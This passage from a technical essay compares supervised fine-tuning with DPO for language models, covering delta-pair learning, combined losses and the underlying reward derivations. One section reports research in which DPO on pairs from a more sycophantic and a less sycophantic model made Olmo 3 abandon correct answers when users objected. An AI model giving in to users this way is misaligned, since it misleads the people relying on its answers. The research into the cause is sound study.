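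The 8B model lost 1.2 points even when SFT trained it on its own answers. Geng and colleagues generated those answers by taking the most probable token at each step, which gives one fixed answer per prompt, so SFT trained the model to narrow its distribution. If they had sampled the answers randomly from the model, the SFT gradient would have averaged zero, because the policy would already match the data.

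Differences in training settings might explain part of the harm. On the filtered data, the SFT learning rates ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and the DPO rates from $10^{-7}$ to $7 \times 10^{-7}$, so every SFT run used a higher rate than any DPO run. In the experiment with the model's own answers, the ranges overlapped, with SFT rates as low as $10^{-7}$, and SFT still lowered the average. A small enough learning rate would reduce the harm towards zero, but there is little reason to think it would make imitating weaker answers improve the model. SFT also used batches of 256 demonstrations and DPO used batches of 32 pairs, which gives DPO eight times as many steps per epoch. The DPO runs used the version of the loss that averages over tokens, with beta at 5 or 10.

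### Two bad teachers

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, which shows why preference training can make a student more accurate than its teacher when imitation can't. The student outputs yes or no for an input vector $x$, with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$ of yes. Two teachers label the same inputs, one more accurately than the other, and both may be less accurate than the student.

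Write $y_c$ for the better teacher's label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. An SFT step on that label moves $\theta$ along

$$\big(y_c - \sigma(\theta \cdot x)\big)\,x$$

The supervised fine-tuning update subtracts the student's own prediction from the teacher's label, so on average it disappears once the student has fitted the labels as well as it can. A preference update takes this expression for the better teacher's label $y_c$ and subtracts the same expression for the worse teacher's label $y_r$. The student's prediction cancels, leaving $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, which doesn't depend on the student. Its average is the better teacher's parameter vector minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length one.

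This difference points partly towards the truth because the better teacher is closer to it. The difference also contains both teachers' errors, and training fails if those errors line up with the student's, which rarely happens when there are many dimensions. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

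But the improvement can be tiny. If the errors of all three are unrelated, the best possible accuracy in this example is about 80.2%. Because the push stays equally strong throughout training, a student that keeps training ends up pointing along the difference itself, and its accuracy falls to about 57%, worse than either teacher's. The theorem therefore fixes the length of training in advance. It also leaves out DPO's sigmoid weight, which would weaken the push as the margins grow.

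### How good do the chosen answers have to be?

Geng and colleagues tested whether preference pairs generated by small models could replace expensive ones. They started with the SFT model from *Tulu 3*, kept the *Tulu 3* prompts and regenerated the answers with small models. In each pair, they labelled the larger model's answer as chosen, without using a judge. Rating the original data with GPT-4o had cost about $10,000.

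| DPO data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | | 63.0 |

These averages cover eleven benchmarks. The 63.4 is the best of five random seeds, but the Tülu team also picked its released model from several seeds. A student that averaged 57.2 thus learned something from the answers of a model that averaged 45.8, though less than from the better answers.

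They then built pairs from all 21 combinations of seven Qwen 2.5 models and ran SFT on the larger models' answers for comparison. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the one being trained, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO helped whichever model wrote the chosen answers, but chosen answers from models stronger than the one being trained added little further gain. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model gained more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. This comparison favours DPO somewhat, because it pairs each source of chosen answers with the rejected model that worked best, and because the model being trained had already been through SFT on answers by people and GPT-4o, which left less to gain from more SFT.

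The size of the quality gap mattered more. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. But pairing the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. In both runs, both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful here because both answers are far better than the student's, so DPO is suppressing good behaviour.

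The Allen Institute for AI used delta pairs to train Olmo 3, a family of open models described in a December 2025 technical report. Its reasoning model had already been through a large SFT stage, and further SFT on answers by Qwen3-32B made it worse. DPO improved the model when those same answers were the chosen half of each pair and answers by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B were the rejected half. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then gave better results when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model.

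This result doesn't quite fit the earlier rule that SFT helps when the model that wrote the answers is stronger than the student, because Qwen3-32B is a capable model more than four times the size of the 7B student. A plausible explanation is that the large SFT stage had already taught the student most of what it could learn from imitating such answers.

### A case where imitation does most of the work

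The results look different when the student has a lot to learn from the chosen answers. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to turn a question into a formal logic program, run it through the Z3 solver, read the result and try again. A teacher model attempts each problem many times. SFT trains the student on the best attempts, which have the right answer and a program that supports it. DPO trains the student to prefer these to attempts that failed or that reached the right answer with weak support. The table shows the share of 7,254 problems that each model solves in all four attempts.

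| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9B | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 27B | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

For the 4B model, SFT supplied about nine tenths of the total gain. The 27B model was nearly perfect from the start. SFT on the same kind of attempts lowered its score slightly, and DPO then raised it above the starting level. The delta learning hypothesis predicts this pattern as a student approaches the quality of its demonstrations, although the drop at 27B was only about 44 problems. The DPO runs started from the SFT models and added the failed attempts as new data, so the last column shows the gain from DPO after SFT, some of which may come from the extra attempts.

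### What does the gap consist of?

Pairing answers from models of different sizes is convenient, but the size difference doesn't explain what the student learns from the pairs. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this for mathematical reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*, with an 8B Nemotron model as the student. They first confirmed that the quality of the chosen answers matters more for SFT than for DPO. SFT on answers by a weak 7B model from the s1 family lowered the student's maths scores, while SFT on answers by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised them. DPO helped about equally with either set of chosen answers. The rejected answers came from a 3B model for the weak set and were R1's own wrong answers for the strong set.

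The researchers then kept using the 3B model to write the rejected answers, but used better and better models for the chosen ones. Maths scores barely changed, but scores in science and coding, which the training data didn't cover, kept rising. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning, and the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened on all of them. The gap in how well each step followed from the last grew from 0.96 to 2.08.

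Lee and colleagues tested whether the useful difference between the chosen and rejected answers is that one is right and the other wrong. They took all the answers from one model and trained a student on each combination of right and wrong. Every combination improved the student's maths score, which started at about 71.1%, even when wrong answers were preferred to right ones. Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised the score to 73.0%, while preferring wrong answers to other wrong answers gave the smallest gain, to 71.9%.

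Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning and not from the final answer. That may be true, but quality doesn't easily explain the last result, since reasoning that leads to a wrong answer should usually be worse. When Llama learned from its own answers, reversing the labels removed the gain. Here the best and worst combinations differ by only 1.1 points, and some of the improvement over the untrained student could come from effects of DPO that have little to do with which answer is better. A run with randomly assigned labels would help to separate those effects from the effect of preferring better answers.

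Their evidence that reasoning quality matters is stronger when they select training pairs by it. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in quality matched or beat training on all 16,500, and selecting pairs by the gap in how well the steps connect helped most consistently.

### When the student learns the authors' habits instead

If $\log(p_c/p_r)$ is the reward, then everything that distinguishes the two authors is part of it, including how long their answers are and whether they like bullet points. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this can drown out the difference in quality. Suppose the chosen model uses some harmless feature in a share $p$ of its answers, the rejected model uses it in a share $q$, and the two write independently. A classifier that looks only at this feature and guesses when it can't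 decide will then pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p - q|$$

Suppose one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. If 90% of the first model's answers and 50% of the second's contain bullet points, DPO can use bullet points as a shortcut. They alone identify the chosen answer in 70% of pairs, counting random guesses when both answers or neither have them. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut. It gets weaker when the answers come from many authors, each of whom sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one.

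They took the dataset that the Olmo 2 developers built for their 1B model, in which a judge model ranks answers from many models, and made new versions, each with answers from a single pair of models. The original data raised the 1B model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. They also trained six other models with 1.5B to 8B parameters. All six improved on average with the original data. When Qwen3-4B's answers were preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's, three got worse and the other three stayed level or gained much less.

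The training logs fit their explanation. Reward accuracy was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the original data, but the resulting models were worse, so the chosen and rejected answers were easier to tell apart for reasons that didn't improve the models. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was the longer one about 82% of the time. On primary-school maths problems, a simple classifier given only formatting could distinguish the two models' answers with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models (50% is chance) and perfectly for another.

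These results seem to contradict those of Geng and colleagues, whose Qwen 2.5 pairs matched the official preference data for both Tülu 3 and the 7B version of Olmo 2. One difference is that the rejected answers in their best dataset were longer on average (777 tokens against 709), so a student couldn't reduce its loss by writing more. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Curci and colleagues also got poor results from pairs of Olmo 2 models whose answers were almost the same length. Geng and colleagues also tuned more settings, including the amount of data. Nobody has yet trained the same student on both sets of pairs with the same settings.

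The original dataset differs from the single pairs in both its judge and the variety of models that wrote its answers. To test variety alone, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and chose between them using the models' general benchmark scores instead of a judge. Compared with single pairs, this raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one student, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third. It didn't help the fourth. All of these gains were well below those from the judged data.

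### A failure that wasn't the loss's fault

DPO on good delta pairs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the pairs. Instella-MoE is an open mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. When Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, trained it on Olmo 3's delta pairs, the DPO loss converged normally, but the model's benchmark scores fell. The same recipe had worked on a dense model.

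They traced the problem to load balancing, a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over a model's sub-networks, or experts. Part of it adjusts a bias for each expert by a fixed amount after every step, regardless of the learning rate. During SFT the learning rate was $10^{-4}$, so the weights could adapt to these adjustments. During DPO it was $8 \times 10^{-8}$, more than a thousand times lower. The biases kept moving while the weights hardly moved, and after training 54% of tokens went to a different top expert than before. With load balancing switched off, the figure was 5% and DPO no longer damaged the model's reasoning.

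Liu and colleagues didn't run SFT on the same answers, so their results don't compare the two losses. They do show that a developer who sees accuracy fall after DPO can't attribute the drop to the loss or the data without checking what else the training program changes.

### Sycophancy from harmless-looking pairs

The second row of the invented table has a real counterpart in Blank and colleagues' measurements of how often Olmo 3 7B gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer, then replied with one of eleven challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagrees. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Later reinforcement learning didn't undo the change.

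The pairs don't appear to teach the model to give in to users. Only 4% have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. None of those shows the model abandoning a right answer. A judge model looking for agreement with the user in general found slightly more in the rejected answers (6.4%) than in the chosen ones (5.9%). When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time.

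The difference comes from which models wrote the answers. In half of Olmo 3's pairs for this model, an answer from Qwen3-32B is preferred to one from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. After training on that half alone, the student gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered this to 0.6%, far below its rate before training. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students on pairs written by different models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two writing models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so this ratio partly reflects the difference in size.

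SFT on the chosen answers from the full dataset produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other preference losses, including IPO and SimPO, produced increases at least as large as DPO's. So most of the effect depends on the contrast with the rejected answers, as the DPO target would suggest. The formula doesn't explain why training on pairs that never show the habit makes it appear in conversations. That depends on how the network generalises from whatever subtle differences remain between the two authors.

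Blank and colleagues filtered out the most suspicious pairs, up to 60,000 of them, with a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, but sycophancy hardly changed. A random sample of about 75,000 delta pairs was enough to produce the full effect.

Changing which models write the answers works better. The other half of the Olmo 3 data for this model comes mostly from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase in sycophancy. The original *Tulu 3* pairs, which also come from many models, slightly lowered that model's sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had Qwen3-32B write every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, DPO more than doubled the model's sycophancy.

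## What happens when the two losses are combined?

Developers normally run SFT first, then use the resulting model as DPO's starting point and reference. They can also add an SFT term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss and minimise the sum. Published coefficients for this term range from 0.001 to 1.

### Why SFT usually comes first

When the SFT model that generated the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute reference model on the chosen answers. This reduces the mismatch between the model that generated the data and the reference model used in DPO.

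With unlimited data the mismatch would be harmless, because the DPO target doesn't depend on who wrote the pairs as long as they cover every answer. Real pairs cover very few answers. Suppose another model wrote the pair for "The sky is", with "Azure." chosen and "Viridian." rejected, and the reference gives each a probability of one in a million. With beta at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 requires a log-ratio difference of 10, which the policy can reach by cutting the probability of "Viridian." to about one in 22 billion. This minimizes the loss, but the model still answers "green." half of the time.

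If the developer first runs SFT on "Azure.", the model starts to give that answer. It probably gives "Viridian." more often too, since the gradients of two answers to one prompt usually overlap. The pair then consists of answers that the model writes.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, compares SFT followed by DPO with alternatives such as adding a small SFT term to the DPO loss. SFT followed by DPO was the most stable option and had the lowest final loss and the highest reward accuracy. However, loss and reward accuracy measure how well the policy fits the labels, and training on the single-author pairs in the previous section also produced high reward accuracy but worse models.

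If the chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes, SFT on them lowers DPO's starting point. A developer with a capable model can instead sample new pairs from it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, covers both offline DPO on fixed pairs and online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training. Both start from an SFT model. The *Tulu 3* and Olmo 3 recipes also put SFT before DPO.

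### When the reference prefers the rejected answer

The reference model can also give the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call such a pair pessimistic in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. As described earlier, DPO can stop correcting a pessimistic pair while the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, which they call premature satisfaction.

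In the paper's example, the chosen answer's log-probability is 3 below the rejected one's under the reference and 1 below under the policy. With beta at 1, the sigmoid factor in the weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. But the betas searched over in the paper's experiments were 0.01 and 0.1, which would lower the factor only to 0.495 or 0.45. At those betas, a comparable drop would need a much larger change in the log-probability gap from reference to policy.

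Many pairs remain pessimistic even with a better reference, including about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs under a Llama-3-8B model already trained with SFT and SimPO. Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, which treats the reference as neutral on pessimistic pairs and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 28.8%. The uncorrected win rate rose more, from 21.9% to 28.5%, which suggests that answers also became longer. That would make sense, because summed log-probabilities tend to make pairs with long chosen answers pessimistic, and HyPO gives those pairs more weight.

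### SFT only, DPO only, or both

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) tested the order of the SFT and DPO stages on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the incorrect label was the rejected one.

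| Training | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The best sequence beat SFT alone by 0.18 percentage points, or about 73 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and chose the best epoch using the same pairs, so they rightly treat the differences as descriptive.

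It isn't clear that these runs used DPO in the usual sense, because the printed loss has no reference term and Feng and Yang never mention a reference model. The omission would matter a lot on this task. The classifier has one logit for each of two labels, so the difference between the labels' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and the sigmoid of that difference is the probability of the correct label. With beta at 1, the printed loss is therefore identical to the SFT cross-entropy. Feng and Yang settled on a beta of 0.2, which changes how fast the gradient shrinks but not its direction on the two logits.

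It is therefore unsurprising that DPO alone nearly matched SFT alone. If the code used no reference model, the DPO stage of "SFT then DPO" was close to further SFT with a softened loss. If it did use one, every example would have started the DPO stage with the same weight, including those the classifier already got right with high confidence.

Their other task is a better test of DPO, because the answers are whole texts. The model continued Shakespeare's sonnets, and DPO trained it to prefer the real continuation to its own. With 97 pairs, the score for overlap with the original rose by 0.19 points, and with 65 pairs on unseen poems, it rose by 0.28. The spread between repeated samples from one SFT model was also 0.28. With 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, DPO never improved on the SFT model. These datasets are tiny, and the results provide little evidence about larger models.

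Ganguly and colleagues had far more data for their logic-program models. Their 4B model solved 7,213 problems at least once both before and after the DPO stage. It solved another 25 only after DPO and another 8 only before it. The share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose by 2.5 points, so DPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. In a separate comparison, more SFT beat DPO on two of four scores and lost on the other two, so some of the benefit of a second stage may come from further training of either kind.

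### Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss

The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

where $\lambda$ is the SFT coefficient. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ again standing for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, a training step moves the parameters along

$$\big(\beta\,\sigma(-m) + \lambda\big)\,s_w \;-\; \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,s_l$$

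The rejected answer keeps its DPO weight, and the chosen answer's weight can no longer drop below $\lambda$.

Adding 5 to both answers' log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged but lowers the combined loss by $5\lambda$, so the chosen answer's own probability now counts. In the worked pair from the first section, the DPO loss was 0.313 both when the two answers fell and when only the chosen one rose. With $\lambda$ at 0.03 and a summed SFT loss, the combined loss is 1.57 in the first case and 1.21 in the second. Both are below the starting value of 1.89, so the combined loss still improves when both answers fall. The chosen answer's fall of 2 adds only 0.06 to the loss, while the DPO term drops by 0.38. $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.19 to cancel that drop.

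The influence of the SFT term depends on how well the policy has already learned the preference pair. The weights below are for $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.03$.

| Margin | Weight on the rejected answer | Weight on the chosen answer | Ratio, chosen to rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.057 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.031 | 46 |

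The SFT term raises the chosen answer's log-probability more strongly than the DPO term does once $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ falls below $\lambda$, which here happens at a margin of about 0.85. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta/2$, the SFT term is stronger from the first step, and if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, it is stronger at every margin.

The ratio in the last column is the quantity $k$ that Chen, Wu and colleagues use to predict whether the chosen answer's probability falls. In the earlier example with gradients of length 1 and 3, $k$ had to be between 1.5 and 6 for the chosen answer to become more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. Adding SFT with a coefficient of 0.03 puts the ratio in this range at the start of training, but once the margin exceeds about 2.75, the ratio is too high and the rejected answer becomes more likely too. Because the ratio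 grows with the margin, a fixed coefficient can be too weak early in training and too strong later.

### How large should the coefficient be?

Yuan and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on Llama-3-8B, and 0.03 worked best. The length-controlled win rate rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the uncorrected win rate stayed at 21.9%. The share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen answer the higher probability rose only slightly, from 55.9% to 56.3%. They chose the coefficient using AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark they used to measure the win rates, so the 1.8-point gain is probably slightly overstated.

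The best value is near the bottom of the range, which seems to favour a small SFT term, and the term may be even smaller than it looks. The range stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4. That is a plausible average per token but far too small for the sum over a long answer, so the code almost certainly averages the SFT loss over tokens, even though the printed formula does not.

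For a 300-token answer, a coefficient of 0.03 on the average token loss equals 0.0001 on the summed loss. DPO's starting weight is 0.005 when beta is 0.01 and 0.05 when beta is 0.1, or 50 and 500 times as much. Even with an SFT coefficient of 0.5, the DPO term would at first put more weight on the chosen answer. Two losses of equal size can have gradients of very different sizes, so the sweep probably never reached the point where SFT dominates.

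This also makes coefficients from different projects hard to compare. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* used 0.001 in its comparison, and the example command in NVIDIA's guide uses 0.1. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports runs with 0 and 1.0, the latter with a beta of 2. Hugging Face lists settings for Mixed Preference Optimization that weight SFT at 1.0 and DPO at 0.8. NVIDIA's library has separate switches for averaging each term over tokens, and changing either one can alter the balance a hundredfold even if the coefficient stays the same. A developer who reuses a coefficient therefore also needs to use the same beta and averaging settings.

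The effect also depends on the task. In the visual experiments, the SFT term made training more stable but risked overfitting on simple examples. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but helped less than filtering out pairs whose two responses were similar.

### The SFT term as protection against a misleading reward

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives the combined loss from a worst-case argument. A reward fitted to a limited set of pairs can be badly wrong about answers that the pairs don't cover, and a policy trained to maximise it will drift towards answers whose reward is mistakenly high. This problem is called over-optimisation, and it can also affect DPO through its implicit reward.

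Their remedy is to look for the policy that does best under an unfavourable reward. For each policy, they pick the reward function $r$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}(r) + \eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference labels, so the reward has to fit the data reasonably well. Within that limit, the reward scores the policy's answers as low as possible relative to those of a baseline policy. The baseline is necessary because the labels determine only differences between rewards. The constant $\eta$ sets how much fit the reward may give up to lower the policy's relative score. A policy that relies on answers the data doesn't cover does poorly, because the data doesn't prevent their reward from being low.

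This looks hard to train, but it reduces to a familiar loss. Under certain conditions, the order can be reversed, so that one first finds the best policy for each reward and then the worst reward. The best policy is the closed-form optimum from the derivation of DPO, and its regularised reward is $\beta \log Z$. The bracket becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

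where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$. Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is beta times the SFT loss on the baseline's answers. The label term becomes the DPO loss, as before. The total is the DPO loss plus an SFT loss with the coefficient $\lambda = \eta\beta$. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization and use the chosen answers as the baseline.

In one example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair ranks the best answer above the second best. A policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving half of the probability to the worst answer, which appears in no pair. Adding the SFT term rules this out and puts all the probability on the best answer. This result depends on the best answer being in the data. If the only pair had ranked the second-best answer above the worst, the SFT term would have pulled the policy towards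 the second best.

Their theorem reflects this limit. It bounds how far the policy can fall short of any other policy that the data cover well, and the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. Covering that one policy is a much milder requirement than the global coverage that Song and colleagues found necessary for DPO. But the bound also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R$ at 5 and 60,000 pairs, the bound is more than 50, although no policy can be worse than another by more than 5. Reversing the order also requires a kind of convexity that linear reward models have and neural networks generally don't.

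So the theorem supports the form of the loss more than any particular setting. It requires a coefficient that shrinks proportionally as the number of pairs grows, which makes sense because the SFT term is meant to compensate for missing data. In experiments based on how two Zephyr models were trained, Liu and colleagues report that the SFT term greatly reduced the fall in the chosen answers' probability and improved results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

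### DPO-Positive, CPO and ORPO

Several methods use a loss that directly encourages a higher probability for the chosen answer. They differ most in what they do with the reference model.

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues (2024), keeps the reference model and subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid, proportional to how far the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen below its reference value. In the worked pair where both answers fell, the chosen answer's log-probability is 2 below its reference value. With a penalty strength of 5 and beta at 0.1, the margin drops from 1 to 0 and the loss returns to 0.693. If the chosen answer is at or above its reference value, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO, whereas an SFT term would keep raising the chosen answer's probability.

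Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Xu and colleagues developed for machine translation, drops the reference model from the DPO loss and adds an SFT term. (A different, constrained method has the same initials.) Dropping the reference model is mathematically the same as using one that gives every answer equal probability, so the contrast between the answers no longer favours fluent text over gibberish, and the SFT term has to provide that preference instead.

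ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), also uses no reference model. It adds a smaller term to the full-weight SFT loss. This term compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers, $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the answer's geometric mean probability per token. ORPO is meant to replace the two training stages with one, so a developer can apply it directly to a pretrained model.

| Loss | Separate pull on the chosen answer | What it compares | Reference model |
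| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | None | Log-ratios | Yes |
| DPO plus an SFT term | Always | Log-ratios | Yes |
| DPO-Positive | Only below the reference level | Log-ratios | Yes |
| CPO | Always | Log-probabilities | No |
| ORPO | Always, as the main term | Log-odds per token | No |

Training without a reference model avoids two forward passes per pair, and the weight on a pair depends on whether the policy itself ranks the answers correctly. However, the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

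Chen, Wu and colleagues found that CPO often raises the probability of both answers, as expected from the table of weights above for well-learned pairs. On Mistral-7B, CPO averaged 35.9% across six benchmarks and DPO 24.3%, because the DPO run had largely broken down. When they rebalanced the two halves of DPO's gradient and kept the reference model, DPO reached 36.4%, so the reference model had not caused the breakdown. On Qwen2.5-7B, where neither run broke down, CPO scored 45.3% and DPO 44.8%.

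## Is supervised fine-tuning itself a form of implicit reward learning?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is implicit reward learning in a weak sense, because every fine-tuned model is the best possible policy for some reward. Bo Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that SFT is a special case of the implicit reward learning in DPO. They argue for this by deriving the SFT loss from a search over rewards. Part of the derivation does link the two losses, but the total variation step violates a condition it depends on.

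### From imitation to a search over rewards

Suppose an expert answers a prompt with distribution $p$. Wang and colleagues look for a policy that stays close to both the expert and the reference model:

$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\pi\,\|\,p) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

They work token by token, but the steps are easier to follow for whole answers. $D_f$ is an f-divergence, which measures the mismatch between $\pi$ and $p$ as the sum of $p(y)\,f(\pi(y)/p(y))$ over all answers $y$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Setting $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

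The reward enters through a standard fact about convex functions, which is that each one is the upper edge of all the straight lines below it. The conjugate $f^*(g)$ is the largest value of $tg - f(t)$ over $t$, and it measures how far a line of slope $g$ must be lowered to stay below $f$. Writing $-r$ for the slope at each answer gives

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,p) = \max_r\;\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_p\big[f^*(-r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\Big\}$$

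The function $r$ assigns a number to every answer, like a reward. The $r$ that attains the maximum is high for answers that the expert gives more often than the policy does, and low for answers that the policy gives more often.

The problem is now to find the best policy against the worst $r$, and its shape allows the two searches to change places. For a fixed reward, the best policy maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ minus the KL penalty. This is the RLHF objective, so the closed-form optimum $\pi_r$ solves it, with a value of $\beta\log Z_r$. Only the search over rewards is left:

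$$\min_r\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p\big[f^*(-r)\big] + \beta\log Z_r\Big\}$$

Replacing the reward with its expression in terms of $\pi_r$ turns this into

$$\min_r\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p\big[f^*(-r) + r\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\log\pi_r(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]\Big\}$$

The second part is beta times the SFT loss, plus a constant from the reference model. For total variation, Wang and colleagues take $f^*(t)=t$, which makes the first part zero and leaves only the SFT loss.

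Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already derived nearly the same formula in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. They interpret it differently, treating $f^*(-r)+r$ as a regulariser added to maximum likelihood and SFT as the case without that regulariser.

### What the theorem adds

Wang and colleagues describe SFT and DPO as searching the same subspace of rewards paired with their optimal policies. But Rafailov and colleagues showed that any policy is optimal for a reward equal to beta times its own log-ratio to the reference policy, so the subspace also includes a model trained on shuffled text or one with random noise added to its weights.

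A second theorem has the same weakness. It identifies a model's logits after SFT with a Q-function, which estimates the total reward to expect after each possible next token. This holds for any softmax policy under its own implicit reward, not just one trained with SFT. To test the idea, Wang and colleagues used the logits to rank the steps of solutions to maths problems. Four models fine-tuned on different quarters of one dataset ranked the steps almost identically, and the rankings of less closely related models also correlated. However, the four models share a starting point, which could explain their agreement, and Wang and colleagues didn't check whether highly ranked steps were more often correct.

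The derivation does add a rule for how SFT selects its reward. $\beta\log Z_r$ is the highest regularised score that any policy can get under $r$, so $\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \beta\log Z_r$ is the expert's average reward minus that score. SFT selects the reward that maximises this difference, which is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring a reward from behaviour. This connection doesn't require an f-divergence, because substituting the formula for $r$ turns the difference directly into $\beta$ times the average log-ratio of the demonstrations.

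However, the reward that SFT learns is less well determined than DPO's, because it depends on the choice of reference model. Suppose the demonstrations for "The sky is" are "blue." 60% of the time, "grey." 30% and "green." 10%. With beta at 1 and the usual reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the fitted policy's implicit reward for "blue." exceeds that for "green." by 2.71. With a uniform reference the gap is 1.79, although the policy is the same. In DPO, the labels determine the reward gaps, so changing the reference model changes the target policy instead.

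### The bound on the reward

Total variation's conjugate is the identity only on an interval, which *f-GAN* (2016), the source of Wang and colleagues' conjugates, gives as $-\tfrac12 \le t \le \tfrac12$. A line steeper than $\tfrac12$ eventually rises above $\tfrac12|t-1|$ however low it starts, so the conjugate is infinite for slopes that steep.

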